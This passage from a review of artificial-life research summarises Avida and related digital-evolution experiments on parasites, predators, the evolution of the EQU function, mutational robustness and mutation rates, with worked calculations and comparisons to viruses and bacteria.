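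To test whether competition allowed six digital species to coexist, Chow and colleagues switched off mutation and reintroduced one of the species in small numbers. It increased, and all six soon approached steady population sizes, so their coexistence did not depend on a constant supply of new mutants. The number of species was highest at intermediate rates of resource inflow, and *How does resource supply affect evolutionary diversification?* (2007) reports a similar peak in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. However, the digital experiment held population size constant at every inflow rate, so it excluded any effect of richer environments supporting more organisms.

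Ray suggested that parasites can help competing hosts coexist. In the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, which had only one type of resource, parasites did preserve old lineages. The most recent common ancestor of the final hosts typically lived 3 percent of the way through runs with parasites, compared with 70 percent of the way through runs without them.

*Ecological Opportunity and Necessity* tested how the effect of parasites on host diversity depends on the number of resources. The experiment divided the same total inflow among 1, 4, 10 or 20 resources, with ten populations for each combination of conditions. Parasites increased host diversity when there was one resource, made no difference when there were four, and reduced it when there were 10 or 20. Even where parasites did not change the amount of diversity, hosts that evolved with them performed much harder operations than those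 that evolved without them.

The reduction at 10 and 20 resources is based on few populations, because parasites died out in five of the ten runs with 10 resources and seven of the ten with 20, and the analysis of diversity excluded those runs. Ray's suggestion therefore has good support in worlds with a single resource, but it does not hold in general.

### Why the hosts survived

Parasites died out in 12 of the 50 original runs by Zaman and colleagues, nearly always after the hosts had evolved one of the harder operations. No host population died out. The design makes host extinction unlikely, because an infected host keeps a fifth of its processor time and parasites cannot survive without hosts.

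Theory suggests another reason. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* finds that hosts and parasites can coexist stably in models where the environment's carrying capacity limits the reproduction of hosts but not parasites. Avida roughly fits these models because its parasites do not occupy cells of their own, whereas hosts and parasites in Tierra competed for the same memory.

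### Networks of hosts and parasites

Once a population contains several types of host and parasite, researchers can draw a network with a link wherever a parasite can infect a host. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that Avida records every such link, which is rarely possible in nature. Depending on which operations evolve, the network may be nested, so that specialised parasites infect some of the same hosts as more general ones. It may also be modular, with separate groups of hosts and parasites that interact mainly among themselves.

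Fortuna and colleagues also describe how to use the matching rule for mutualism. If "plant" and "pollinator" programs perform the same operation, both gain processor time. The experimenter sets the effect of a match, so the same match can take most of a host's processor time or benefit both partners.

Strona and Lafferty (2016), in *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile*, evolved 100 host-parasite networks under randomly chosen settings. The networks averaged about 20 types of host and 20 of parasite, according to *Forbidden versus permitted interactions*. Strona and Lafferty then stopped mutation, let the hosts compete, and recorded the order in which they died out. Finally, they deleted hosts from each network one at a time and counted how many parasites still had a host.

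Deleting hosts in the recorded order caused the networks to lose parasites almost as slowly as possible. Random deletion, which represented a change in the environment, caused faster losses, and the gap was wider in networks that had spent longer under stable conditions. The parasites had specialised on hosts that rarely died out, which helped only while those hosts remained safe. Data on fish and their parasites showed a similar pattern. Parasites could not evolve towards new hosts during the deletion test, so its results apply to sudden change.

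In Strona and Lafferty's experiments, parasites initially took all of a host's processor time but could evolve to take less. Strona and Lafferty kept only the runs in which both hosts and parasites survived, so the results are not a good test of whether parasites can destroy their hosts.

### Predators and prey

Predators in Avida interact with prey through behaviour rather than by matching operations. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), Wagner, Zaman and colleagues placed organisms on a grid with food and gave them instructions for sensing, turning and moving. A mutation could add an attack instruction, and an organism that used it to kill another became a predator. They ran 30 populations in which predators could evolve and 30 in which they could not, each for about 19,500 prey generations.

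Prey that evolved with predators based 9.4 percent of their actions on sensory information, compared with 5.0 percent for prey that evolved without them. Adding barriers to the landscape had no detectable effect. Wagner and colleagues also took predators from the middle of each run and tested them against prey from different times. The predators attacked later prey less often, so the prey's defences had improved.

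This was only partly an arms race, because attack rates kept falling during periods when the prey's use of sensory information hardly changed. Wagner and colleagues call the pattern a "strategy chase", in which prey move among behaviours that are about equally complex but differ in how well they work against the current predators.

Prey that evolved with predators also became better at finding food. When the experimenters hid food from the prey's sensors, fitness fell by about 10 percent in these prey and by less than 1 percent in prey that had evolved without predators. In new worlds without predators, a typical population of prey that had evolved with predators won about 23 of its 30 contests against prey that had not. Wagner and colleagues think the prey found food by reusing their methods of sensing and fleeing. The tests show that these prey used their senses to feed, but not where the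 code for doing so came from.

As with the parasites, the design ruled out one outcome. Predators could never eliminate prey that were slow to evolve a defence, because attacks could not succeed when fewer than 700 prey remained.

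## Controlled experiments on complex features and repeatability

In the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, harder operations brought no extra reward, and hosts evolved the hardest one, EQU, only in the presence of parasites. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports an earlier Avida experiment that produced EQU without parasites by making the rewards rise with difficulty. Darwin argued that an organ as complex as the eye must have evolved through many intermediate forms, some of which served other functions, but most of those forms are extinct and few left fossils. Lenski and colleagues used Avida because they could recover every intermediate form in a lineage.

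### Nine functions built from NAND

This experiment rewarded the same nine logic functions as Avida's default world. The inputs are 32-bit strings, and an organism earns a reward only if its output is correct at all 32 positions. Organisms build every function from the instruction *nand*, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 everywhere else.

| Function | Output is 1 where | *nand* steps needed | Reward (multiplies processor time by) |
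|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one chosen input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one chosen input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are equal | 5 | 32 |

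The reward for a function is 2^*n*, where *n* is the smallest number of *nand* steps that can produce it. An organism receives the reward for each function only once in its life, and the rewards multiply. An organism that performs all nine functions therefore gets 2^25 (about 34 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

Five *nand* operations can produce EQU. With the inputs 1100 and 1010, the first *nand* gives 0111. Applying *nand* to that result and each input in turn gives 1011 and 1101. Applying it to those two strings gives 0110, and applying it to 0110 and itself gives 1001, which has a 1 wherever the inputs are equal. Every intermediate string is also the correct output of a simpler function in the table. 0111 is NAND, 1011 and 1101 are the two forms of OR_N, and 0110 is XOR. A real program also needs instructions to keep track of these strings.

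### With and without rewards for simpler functions

Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations, each with 3,600 copies of the same ancestor. Its genome had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25 percent chance of changing when an organism copied it, and each offspring had a 5 percent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 percent chance of losing one. The ancestor's offspring carried 0.225 mutations on average. Each run lasted 100,000 updates, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. The runs differed only in their random numbers.

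EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that received all the rewards, but in none of another 50 that Lenski and colleagues rewarded only for EQU. Chance does not plausibly explain a difference this large. The number of genotypes produced does not explain it either, since the populations rewarded only for EQU produced more, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million in the others. Both numbers are tiny beside the roughly 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions.

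### One lineage, step by step

In one successful population, Lenski and colleagues traced the ancestry of the most common final genotype. They counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. The lineage had 344 steps over many thousands of generations, and EQU first appeared at step 111.

Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect on it, and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the helpful steps added a logic function, and in six of these the organism lost a simpler function as it gained a harder one.

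Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent. These mutations may have spread only because a helpful mutation soon arose in the same genome, a process known as hitchhiking. Two others reduced fitness by more than half. One of them disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the lineage, at a distant site in the genome, removed the harm. The other, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but the next step in their line of descent produced EQU. To test whether the harmful mutation had contributed, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the new function depended on the harmful mutation.

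They also replaced each of that organism's 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing, and EQU disappeared in 35 cases. Of these 35 necessary instructions, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of those were already in the lineage before the final mutation. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of the 35, so selection could preserve those instructions before EQU existed.

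EQU evolved gradually, although someone who saw only the finished organism might conclude otherwise because removing any one of 35 parts destroys the function. The lineage shows that the parts accumulated while serving other functions, and that the last mutation made them work together in a new way.

The other successful populations took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU. The change that produced EQU was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and a double mutation in four. Before that change, the organisms performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, and in 20 of the 23 populations the change destroyed at least one of them. In five populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that harmful step.

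### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

Three cases do not establish whether harmful mutations generally help populations adapt. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) compared populations in which such mutations could occur with populations in which they could not. Covert's doctoral dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), describes an earlier version of these experiments in detail.

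Each mutant offspring first ran on a separate virtual processor, which calculated its fitness before it entered the population. If the mutation had lowered fitness, the software removed it in one of two ways. It either restored the parent's genome, which reduced the total number of mutations, or tried new mutations until it found an acceptable one, which kept the mutation rate constant but increased the share of lethal mutations. Covert used both methods, and also ran versions that replaced lethal mutations as well or that ignored fitness changes of less than 1 percent. Each treatment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms and lasted about 45,000 generations.

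All five treatments without harmful mutations ended with lower median fitness than the ordinary populations. The methods had different side effects, so a side effect is unlikely to explain all five results. Still, in every treatment at least one population did as well as the best ordinary ones. Populations could therefore reach high fitness without harmful mutations, but they did so less often.

Covert also removed neutral mutations, which do not affect fitness. This clearly lowered median fitness in three of five treatments. When he removed both neutral and harmful mutations, the populations hardly adapted. Harmful mutations had apparently made up for part of the loss of neutral ones.

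To test individual mutations, Covert started new populations from an organism with a harmful mutation and others from its parent, then blocked all further harmful mutations in both groups. If the original mutation had made later improvements possible, the populations that started with it should end up fitter than the others. In one case he examined, the harmful mutation replaced an earlier change that had made copying slightly faster but had made EQU, which gave a large advantage, difficult or impossible to evolve.

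Such events were rare. In a summary of the published work, Covert reports only 36 candidate stepping stones in 50 populations, of which 11 proved necessary for the population's further evolution. The benefit of harmful mutations in these experiments therefore came from a handful of them, and nearly all the rest were just harmful. *From Bad to Good*, a study of simulated RNA molecules, found reversals much more often. Nearly a third of the mutations in the successful lineage were harmful when they arose, and later mutations made more than half of these neutral or beneficial. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Covert's 11 had to be necessary for further evolution, not just lose their harmful effect.

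Covert and colleagues found that raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially reduced or eliminated the long-term benefit of harmful mutations, but allowing organisms to recombine their genomes did not.

In *Evolution*, a commentary on the EQU experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) give a calculation that helps explain the effect of a low mutation rate. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate *μ*₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*. Its carriers last for about 1/*s* generations, during which a second mutation that makes the combination beneficial arises at rate *μ*₂. Such pairs accumulate at a rate of about *μ*₁*μ*₂/*s*, compared with *μ*₁ for a single beneficial mutation.

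At the settings Lenski and colleagues used, a given instruction changes into another given one with probability 0.0025/25, or 1 in 10,000, each time an organism copies it. If the harmful mutation halves fitness, a specific pair accumulates 5,000 times more slowly than a specific beneficial mutation, or 5 million times more slowly if mutation is 1,000 times rarer. Barton and Zuidema conclude that such pairs would be unlikely to accumulate by selection in most real organisms, although they mention some biological examples. The size of the effect in Avida is therefore not a good estimate for organisms with much lower mutation rates.

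### Did the rewards determine the path?

One objection to the EQU experiment is that the experimenters, by designing the rewards, also determined the steps that led to EQU. Barton and Zuidema point out that EQU evolved because the reward system provided beneficial steps leading up to it. The five-step example supports them, since every intermediate result earns a reward.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck". They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that EQU never evolved without them. This answers the objection if the question is whether evolution works as Darwin described, by building complex features from useful simpler ones. Both results fit that account, since EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations with useful intermediates and in none of 50 without them.

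They also tested whether EQU depended on a particular route. They removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations under each. EQU evolved at least once under all 36, so no single function or pair of functions was essential. It evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when all the functions earned rewards. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance, so removing rewards may well have made EQU somewhat less likely.

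The rewards also did not specify how to compute anything, and the first organisms to perform EQU did so in many different ways. Most of them had to lose a rewarded function to gain EQU, so their route was less direct than you might expect from the table.

The objection still partly holds, because people chose a set of tasks in which the easy ones are components of the hard one, and made the rewards grow exponentially with difficulty. The experiment also tested nothing between removing two rewards and removing all eight, so it does not show how few rewarded intermediates are enough.

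The size of the rewards also matters. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) repeated this kind of experiment in Avida with much smaller rewards. When the effect on fitness was about 0.075 or less, no new logic operations evolved, and populations lost those they already had. Half of the operations evolved at about 0.2, and all of them evolved with Avida's default rewards.

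Nelson and Sanford's result is a real limit on the EQU experiment, but 0.075 is unlikely to be a general threshold, because the threshold should depend on how often copying errors destroy the function. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, the first organisms to perform EQU needed a median of 28 instructions to do so. At an error rate of 0.25 percent per instruction, about 7 percent of offspring would have an error in at least one of them. A benefit of less than about 7 percent could not make up for that loss. At a tenth of that error rate, a benefit of less than 1 percent could be enough.

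The EQU experiment is thus strong evidence that selection can assemble a complex function when the environment rewards simpler functions enough along the way. The experiment's design cannot show how often other environments offer such a series of rewards.

### Running evolution again

The 50 populations that received all the rewards had the same ancestor and the same rules, but only 23 evolved EQU. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had asked what would happen if someone could "replay life's tape" from an early point in its history, and he expected very different organisms. He thought the experiment impossible, but researchers can run a digital version by changing only the random seed.

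Taylor and Hallam's *Replaying the Tape* (1998) was the first systematic study of this kind for self-copying programs. They used Cosmos, a system similar to Tierra in which programs must also collect energy. They ran it 19 times from the same 64 ancestors, capped the population at 800 programs, and changed only the random seed between runs.

Five of Taylor and Hallam's twelve measures, including population size and age at death, changed little during the runs and were similar in all of them. The other seven, including program length, the time needed to reproduce and the diversity of the population, followed noticeably different courses in some runs. Taylor and Hallam sampled these seven at ten points in each run and compared the runs in pairs. For each pair they calculated the average difference, then tested how often randomly swapping the two runs' values would produce an average at least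 as large. They estimated that each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others.

Taylor and Hallam then compared how much each measure changed from one sample to the next, instead of its absolute value. The significant differences almost disappeared. They suggest that all the runs behave in the same general way, and that small early differences build up into different outcomes. This is plausible, but ten samples from each run give only nine changes to compare, so the test could easily have missed real differences in behaviour.

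Taylor and Hallam also derived a rule for deciding how many runs an experiment needs. If a repeat has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original run, the chance that *n* repeats all resemble it is at most (2/3)^*n*. This falls below 5 percent when *n* is 8, so they recommend eight repeats, or nine runs in total. Nine runs can reveal that outcomes vary, but they are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. An outcome that arises in one run out of ten has a 39 percent chance of never appearing in nine runs.

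The researchers doubted that biologists could learn much about contingency in nature from the results, because the populations were small and the programs had few interactions. Chance may matter more, or less, where parasites and competitors shape one another's evolution.

Researchers have also used replays to study particular traits. According to Ferguson and Ofria (2023), Yedid and colleagues used them in 2008 to investigate how traits evolve again after an extinction. Ferguson and Ofria studied associative learning, which rarely evolves in Avida, to find out how earlier mutations make such a trait more likely to appear.

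### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Repeated runs from one ancestor show how much chance affects the outcome, but not how much the ancestor's history does. Measuring both requires several replicate populations from each of several ancestors with different histories.

Michael Travisano and colleagues first did this with bacteria. They took 12 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations, started three new populations from each, and let these evolve on maltose for another 1,000. Suppose, in a smaller example, that two ancestors have trait values of 2 and 4. Three populations descended from the first end at 9, 10 and 11, and three from the second end at 11, 12 and 13.

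- Adaptation is the shift in the overall average, here from 3 to 11.
- Chance is the spread among populations with the same ancestor, since they began identical and lived under the same conditions.
- History is the difference between groups with different ancestors, here between averages of 10 and 12.

In the bacteria, adaptation to maltose largely erased the fitness differences that had built up on glucose. Travisano and colleagues speculated that a much longer history might leave differences too large for selection to remove.

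In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved digital organisms adapted to one environment into others. The populations adapted quickly, though their history still had a significant effect on fitness. When the old and new environments were similar, adaptation was slower and mattered less, and history mattered more.

Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, tested the speculation about long histories directly. They evolved ten Avida populations from one ancestor for 500,000 updates, or about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. They took the most common genotype from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, giving 30 founders with shallow, intermediate or deep histories.

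Each founder then started ten populations in each of two new environments. The Overlapping environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the Orthogonal environment rewarded only the new ones. The 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates.

In the Overlapping environment, adaptation contributed several times as much to fitness as history did when the history was shallow. With deep histories, history contributed as much as adaptation or slightly more. In the Orthogonal environment, adaptation contributed about the same amount whatever the depth of history. Its contribution overtook that of even the deepest history within a few thousand updates, although the founders had spent five times as long in the old environment as their descendants spent in the new one. All ten original populations showed this contrast between the environments, which would happen by chance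 about once in 500 experiments.

These results agree with those of Wagenaar and Adami, but they do not necessarily mean that a long history prevents adaptation. In the Overlapping environment, founders kept the rewards for everything they could already do. Those with deep histories started with high fitness and probably had less left to gain, which would reduce the measured contribution of adaptation even if nothing blocked it. In the Orthogonal environment, their old abilities earned nothing, fitness collapsed, and all the founders had much to gain. But the contribution of history also grew with depth in both environments, so smaller gains from adaptation do not fully explain the change.

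Genome length followed a different pattern because it had little effect on fitness. Adaptation contributed almost nothing to its evolution in either environment. Differences between founders persisted, and were larger when the founders had longer histories. Bundy and colleagues note that experiments with microbes and earlier work with digital organisms have also mostly shown that selection tends to make populations more alike in traits that strongly affect fitness, while chance and history have more influence on other traits.

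## Controlled experiments on mutation rates and robustness

A digital organism that copies itself quickly may leave few descendants if mutations ruin most of its copies. When mutations are common, selection can favour a slower organism whose offspring usually survive their mutations. An organism's mutational robustness is the degree to which its offspring stay viable despite mutations. Copying errors had probably killed some of Ray's Tierra communities, and researchers later used Avida to study how populations adapt to high mutation rates.

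### Why a slower copier can win

For over 30 years, population geneticists relied on a result that Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama published in 1966. It gives the average fitness of an asexual population as e^(−*U*) times the fitness of its fastest copier, where *U* is the average number of mutations per copy. Wilke and Adami (2003) point out in *Evolution of mutational robustness* that this holds only if the fastest copier has no neutral mutations. Otherwise, genomes can differ in the share of mutations they tolerate, and selection can act on that difference.

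Suppose a fraction *v* of mutations are neutral and the rest are lethal. Each copy then carries *U*(1 − *v*) lethal mutations on average. If mutations occur independently, the chance that a copy carries none is e^(−*U*(1 − *v*)). A type that makes *w* copies per unit of time therefore grows at the rate *w* × e^(−*U*(1 − *v*)). In the following example, type A copies itself faster and type B is more robust.

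| Mutations per copy (*U*) | Growth rate of A (*w* = 1.5, *v* = 0.3) | Growth rate of B (*w* = 1.0, *v* = 0.7) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.86 | A |
| 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Tie |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.64 | B |

The two types grow at the same rate when *U* equals the logarithm of A's speed advantage divided by the difference in *v*, which is ln 1.5 / 0.4, or about 1.01. At *U* = 1.5, if the types start in equal numbers, B outnumbers A by about 280 to 1 after 50 units of time. If A copied itself ten times as fast as B, the value of *U* at which their growth rates are equal would rise only to about 5.8, because the formula uses the logarithm of the speed ratio.

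This model assumes that all of an organism's viable descendants are equally robust, but a neutral mutation can change how many later mutations are neutral. For example, suppose three genotypes replicate equally fast and form a row, each one mutation away from the next, with every other mutation lethal. The middle genotype has two viable neighbours and the others have one each. It therefore loses fewer offspring to lethal mutations, and its share of the population settles at about 41 percent instead of a third. Wilke and Adami describe a general result of this kind, in which a population gathers where viable genotypes are most densely connected. The growth formula still works if *v* is an average over the whole group of related mutants, which theorists call a quasispecies.

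A robust type also has to start as a single mutant among faster-copying competitors. Wilke and Adami report that such a mutant has a chance of taking over whenever the strain it would grow into has a higher overall growth rate than its competitors. The mutant's own copying speed has little effect on that chance.

### Fast strains against robust strains

Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and colleagues tested the prediction in Avida in 2001 and called the effect "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing fitness as height on a landscape where similar genomes lie close together. A fast-replicating but fragile organism sits on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations sharply reduce fitness, while a robust organism sits on a lower, flatter one.

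In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) took 40 strains that had already evolved in Avida and let each evolve for another 1,000 generations in two environments that differed only in mutation rate. The rates were 0.5 and 2 mutations per genome each time an organism reproduced. In most pairs, the strain from the low-rate environment, A, ended up copying itself faster than the strain from the high-rate environment, B. The researchers chose 12 pairs in which A was at least 50 percent faster, including two in which it was more than ten times as fast.

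The two strains in each pair then competed at a range of mutation rates, with the same rate for both. In all 12 pairs, A won at low rates and B won at high rates. B began to win at between 0.88 and about 3.6 mutations per genome, and at 1.25 or less in seven pairs. The genomes had 54 to 272 instructions, so one mutation per genome meant an error in roughly 0.4 to 1.9 percent of instructions.

Wilke and Adami explain that one can predict the changeover by measuring each strain's average fitness at different mutation rates and finding where the two curves cross. This supports the proposed explanation better than the competitions alone would. The experiment shows that slower, more robust organisms can win, but not how often evolution produces such a contest, because the 12 pairs were chosen for a large speed difference.

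Comas and colleagues repeated the competitions and questioned the exact changeover rates. Avida gives organisms random starting priorities so that they do not all try to reproduce at once. The original experiment reused one set of priorities for all competitions within a pair, while Comas and colleagues drew a new set for every competition. B still won at high mutation rates, but the average changeover rate rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 at the original population size. Of the 11 pairs with a clear pattern, the changeover rate was higher than before in eight, unchanged in two and much lower in one.

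They concluded that RNA viruses, which typically have about one mutation per genome or fewer, probably do not mutate fast enough for the effect to matter. This seems too strong, because the original experiment excluded pairs with small speed differences. In an example from Wilke and Adami, A copies itself only 10 percent faster than B, with *v* equal to 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and the winner changes at 0.48 mutations per genome. The repeated experiment is still a good reason not to apply Avida's rates to viruses.

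The flatter type does not always win at high mutation rates either. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports competitions between steep and flat types in another simulated system. The steep types won all but one, and in that one the mutation rate was close to the highest the steep type could withstand.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is part of fitness, just as copying speed is. This agrees with defining fitness as the expected number of viable offspring. At a high enough mutation rate, the slower organism in these experiments is the fitter one, although the phrase "survival of the flattest" can also wrongly suggest that the less fit organism wins.

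### Tests in viruses

In 2003, Wilke and Adami considered the evidence from viruses weak. They discussed an often-cited experiment with vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. One strain took over when it made up a tenth of the starting population, but not when it made up a thousandth. More robust competitors might have suppressed the strain, but it could also have disappeared by chance or had an advantage only when common.

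*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* tested the prediction more directly in the same virus by competing a faster-replicating population against a more robust one. The faster population won in ordinary conditions, but the robust one won when the researchers added chemicals that cause mutations, the same reversal as in Avida. This matters for medicine because some proposed antiviral treatments work by raising a virus's mutation rate until it can no longer survive.

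*Evolution of mutational robustness in an RNA virus* tested a related prediction in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses infect one cell, a working gene from one can compensate for a defective gene in another, which should weaken selection for robustness. As predicted, viruses that had evolved with frequent co-infection were more sensitive to random mutations than viruses that had evolved with little co-infection.

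### What makes a digital genome robust

*Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999), by Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues, compared simple organisms, which had evolved only to copy themselves quickly, with complex ones, which had also evolved to perform rewarded mathematical operations. The researchers introduced millions of single and multiple mutations and measured their effects on fitness. On average, single mutations did less harm to the complex organisms. One possible reason is that a mutation in a complex organism often damages a rewarded operation but leaves copying intact, while a simple organism has little to damage besides its copying routine.

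They also measured whether mutations interact. If two mutations each reduce fitness to 90 percent and act independently, an organism with both should have 81 percent of its original fitness. The organisms were usually fitter than this predicts, especially the complex ones. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, reports that the results agreed with Lenski's earlier work on bacteria, which had contradicted an influential theory that harmful mutations tend to make each other worse.

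Organisms that adapt to high mutation rates seem to become robust in another way. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, found that the average harm from a mutation fell as organisms adapted to such rates, and in many cases up to 30 percent of mutations ended up neutral. Mutations also became more independent of each other. They think evolution had separated vital parts of the genome that previously depended on one another. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* similarly finds, in another computational model, that organisms are more robust when their genes interact less and each gene affects fewer traits.

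Wilke and Adami note that digital organisms become more robust at high mutation rates even when the experimenter fixes genome length, though they usually copy themselves more slowly as a result. Wilke and Adami suggest that redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions both contribute, but in 2003 they did not have a good explanation of what makes these genomes robust.

### Does population size matter?

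David Krakauer and Joshua Plotkin argued in 2002 that small populations should favour redundancy and other mechanisms that hide the effects of harmful mutations. They expected large populations to do better without such mechanisms, because selection removes harmful mutations efficiently when their effects are visible. Their argument contradicts a common assumption among biologists that selection for robustness works poorly in small populations.

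In *Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate*, Elena, Wilke and colleagues (2007) evolved 160 Avida populations with different combinations of size and mutation rate for about 10,000 generations, then measured the robustness of each population's most common genotype. Robustness tended to rise with mutation rate and fall with population size, as Krakauer and Plotkin had predicted. However, fitter genotypes tended to be less robust, which accounted for part of the effect of population size.

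In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán (2008) also found that high mutation rates favoured robustness, but population size mattered only in combination with mutation rate. They analysed only the 62 of their 180 evolved organisms that could perform all four rewarded tasks. Excluding the others, which had adapted less well, may have hidden an effect of population size.

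A laboratory experiment with proteins gave the opposite result. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) reports that proteins evolved greater robustness only when the population was large enough. The results may differ because digital organisms could also evolve faster copying and the ability to perform new tasks, and large populations may have gained these at the expense of robustness. The protein experiment used neutral evolution, in which variants only had to keep working. A large population then contains many variants at once, and the more robust ones leave more working descendants.

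Slightly harmful mutations can also spread through small populations by chance. A standard approximation gives the probability that a mutation which reduces fitness by a fraction *s* takes over a population of *N* asexual organisms as (e^(2*s*) − 1)/(e^(2*Ns*) − 1). For a neutral mutation, the probability is 1/*N*. In a population of 100, a mutation that reduces fitness by 1 percent is about a third as likely to take over as a neutral one. A mutation that reduces fitness by 10 percent has almost no chance of taking over, and the same is true of the 1 percent mutation in a population of 10,000.

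A small population can keep its fitness more easily if few of its possible mutations are slightly harmful, even if many are lethal. This property is called drift robustness, after genetic drift, the random change in how common genotypes are. In Avida, genomes from small populations had fewer possible mutations with small harmful effects than genomes from large ones. Selection need not have favoured drift robustness for its own sake, because small populations would tend to lose any fit genome that lacked it.

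Chance can also make genomes longer. In other Avida runs, very small populations evolved larger genomes partly because slightly harmful insertions spread. The extra instructions could later acquire functions. Large populations also evolved larger genomes, but mainly through beneficial insertions. The very small populations were more likely to die out.

### Robustness and later adaptation

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues show mathematically that robustness can help or hinder adaptation, depending on the population size, the mutation rate and how fitness varies among genotypes. Robustness can slow adaptation because mutations with little effect give selection less variation to act on. But it also lets a population accumulate genetic differences that may later become useful.

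Elena and Sanjuán tested this by moving organisms to new environments. They first compared the most robust and the most fragile of their 62 organisms, which had similar fitness. In the fragile organism, 89 percent of mutations were harmful, 10 percent neutral and 0.5 percent beneficial. In the robust one, 57 percent were harmful, 40 percent neutral and 3.3 percent beneficial.

Each organism founded 50 populations at each mutation rate in an environment that rewarded four new tasks as well as the original four. At 0.3 mutations per genome, descendants of the fragile organism adapted faster for about 500 updates, and then descendants of the robust one overtook them. At a tenth of that rate, the robust organism's descendants took about 6,500 updates to overtake the others.

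Elena and Sanjuán argue that robust populations are at an early disadvantage because selection removes mildly harmful mutations from them more slowly. The organisms reproduce asexually, so a beneficial mutation that arises in a genome with these defects has to spread together with them. Over a longer period, the greater genetic variety gives robust populations access to more improvements.

The long-term advantage was much less clear in a harder environment with 77 rewarded tasks. Even in the simpler environment, the correlation between robustness and adaptation across all 62 organisms never exceeded about 0.26, so comparing only the two extreme organisms makes the benefit look more dependable than it was. After 1,000 updates at 0.3 mutations per genome, the robust organism's descendants had lost about a quarter of their robustness, while the fragile organism's descendants had become more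 robust.

### When the mutation rate can evolve

In the experiments described so far, the researchers set the mutation rate. In the Avida study *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Clune and colleagues (2008) made it heritable. They first ran populations at different fixed rates to find which produced the most adaptation. When they then let the rate evolve, it settled far below that optimum.

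The growth formula helps explain why. Suppose a lineage has 1 mutation per copy, the rest of the population has 0.9, and 30 percent of mutations are neutral. The lineage leaves about 7 percent fewer viable offspring per generation than the rest. If it begins with 36 of 3,600 organisms and gains no beneficial mutation, it will be down to about one organism after 50 generations. A higher mutation rate reduces the number of viable offspring immediately but helps the lineage only when a beneficial mutation arises, and by then the lineage may have disappeared.

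The delay is longest on a rugged landscape, where a population often has to pass through less fit genotypes to reach better ones. Clune and colleagues tested this explanation on a simplified landscape without these valleys, and mutation rates evolved close to the optimum. When they added valleys, the rates again evolved too low. This is convincing evidence that ruggedness caused the low rates in their system. A population therefore does not reliably evolve the mutation rate that is best for it in the long run. Language-model replicators that stopped mutating may be another example.

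But selection does not always lower the mutation rate. In asexual populations, a gene that raises the rate can spread by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation that it helped to produce, and some experimental populations of *E. coli* have evolved higher mutation rates. The outcome depends on whether beneficial mutations arise often enough to outweigh the effects of the additional harmful ones. Greater robustness reduces those harmful effects. In the example above, if 70 percent of mutations were neutral, the lineage with the higher rate would leave only about 3 percent fewer viable offspring per generation.

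## Controlled experiments on cooperation, altruism and division of labor

An altruist benefits other organisms but reduces its own reproduction. Ray thought kinship had helped Tierra's social organisms to spread, but he never varied how closely neighbours were related. Later experimenters controlled relatedness and the effects of helping on the altruist and the recipient, or gave programs a way to help or harm each other and recorded whether they used it.

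### Hamilton's rule

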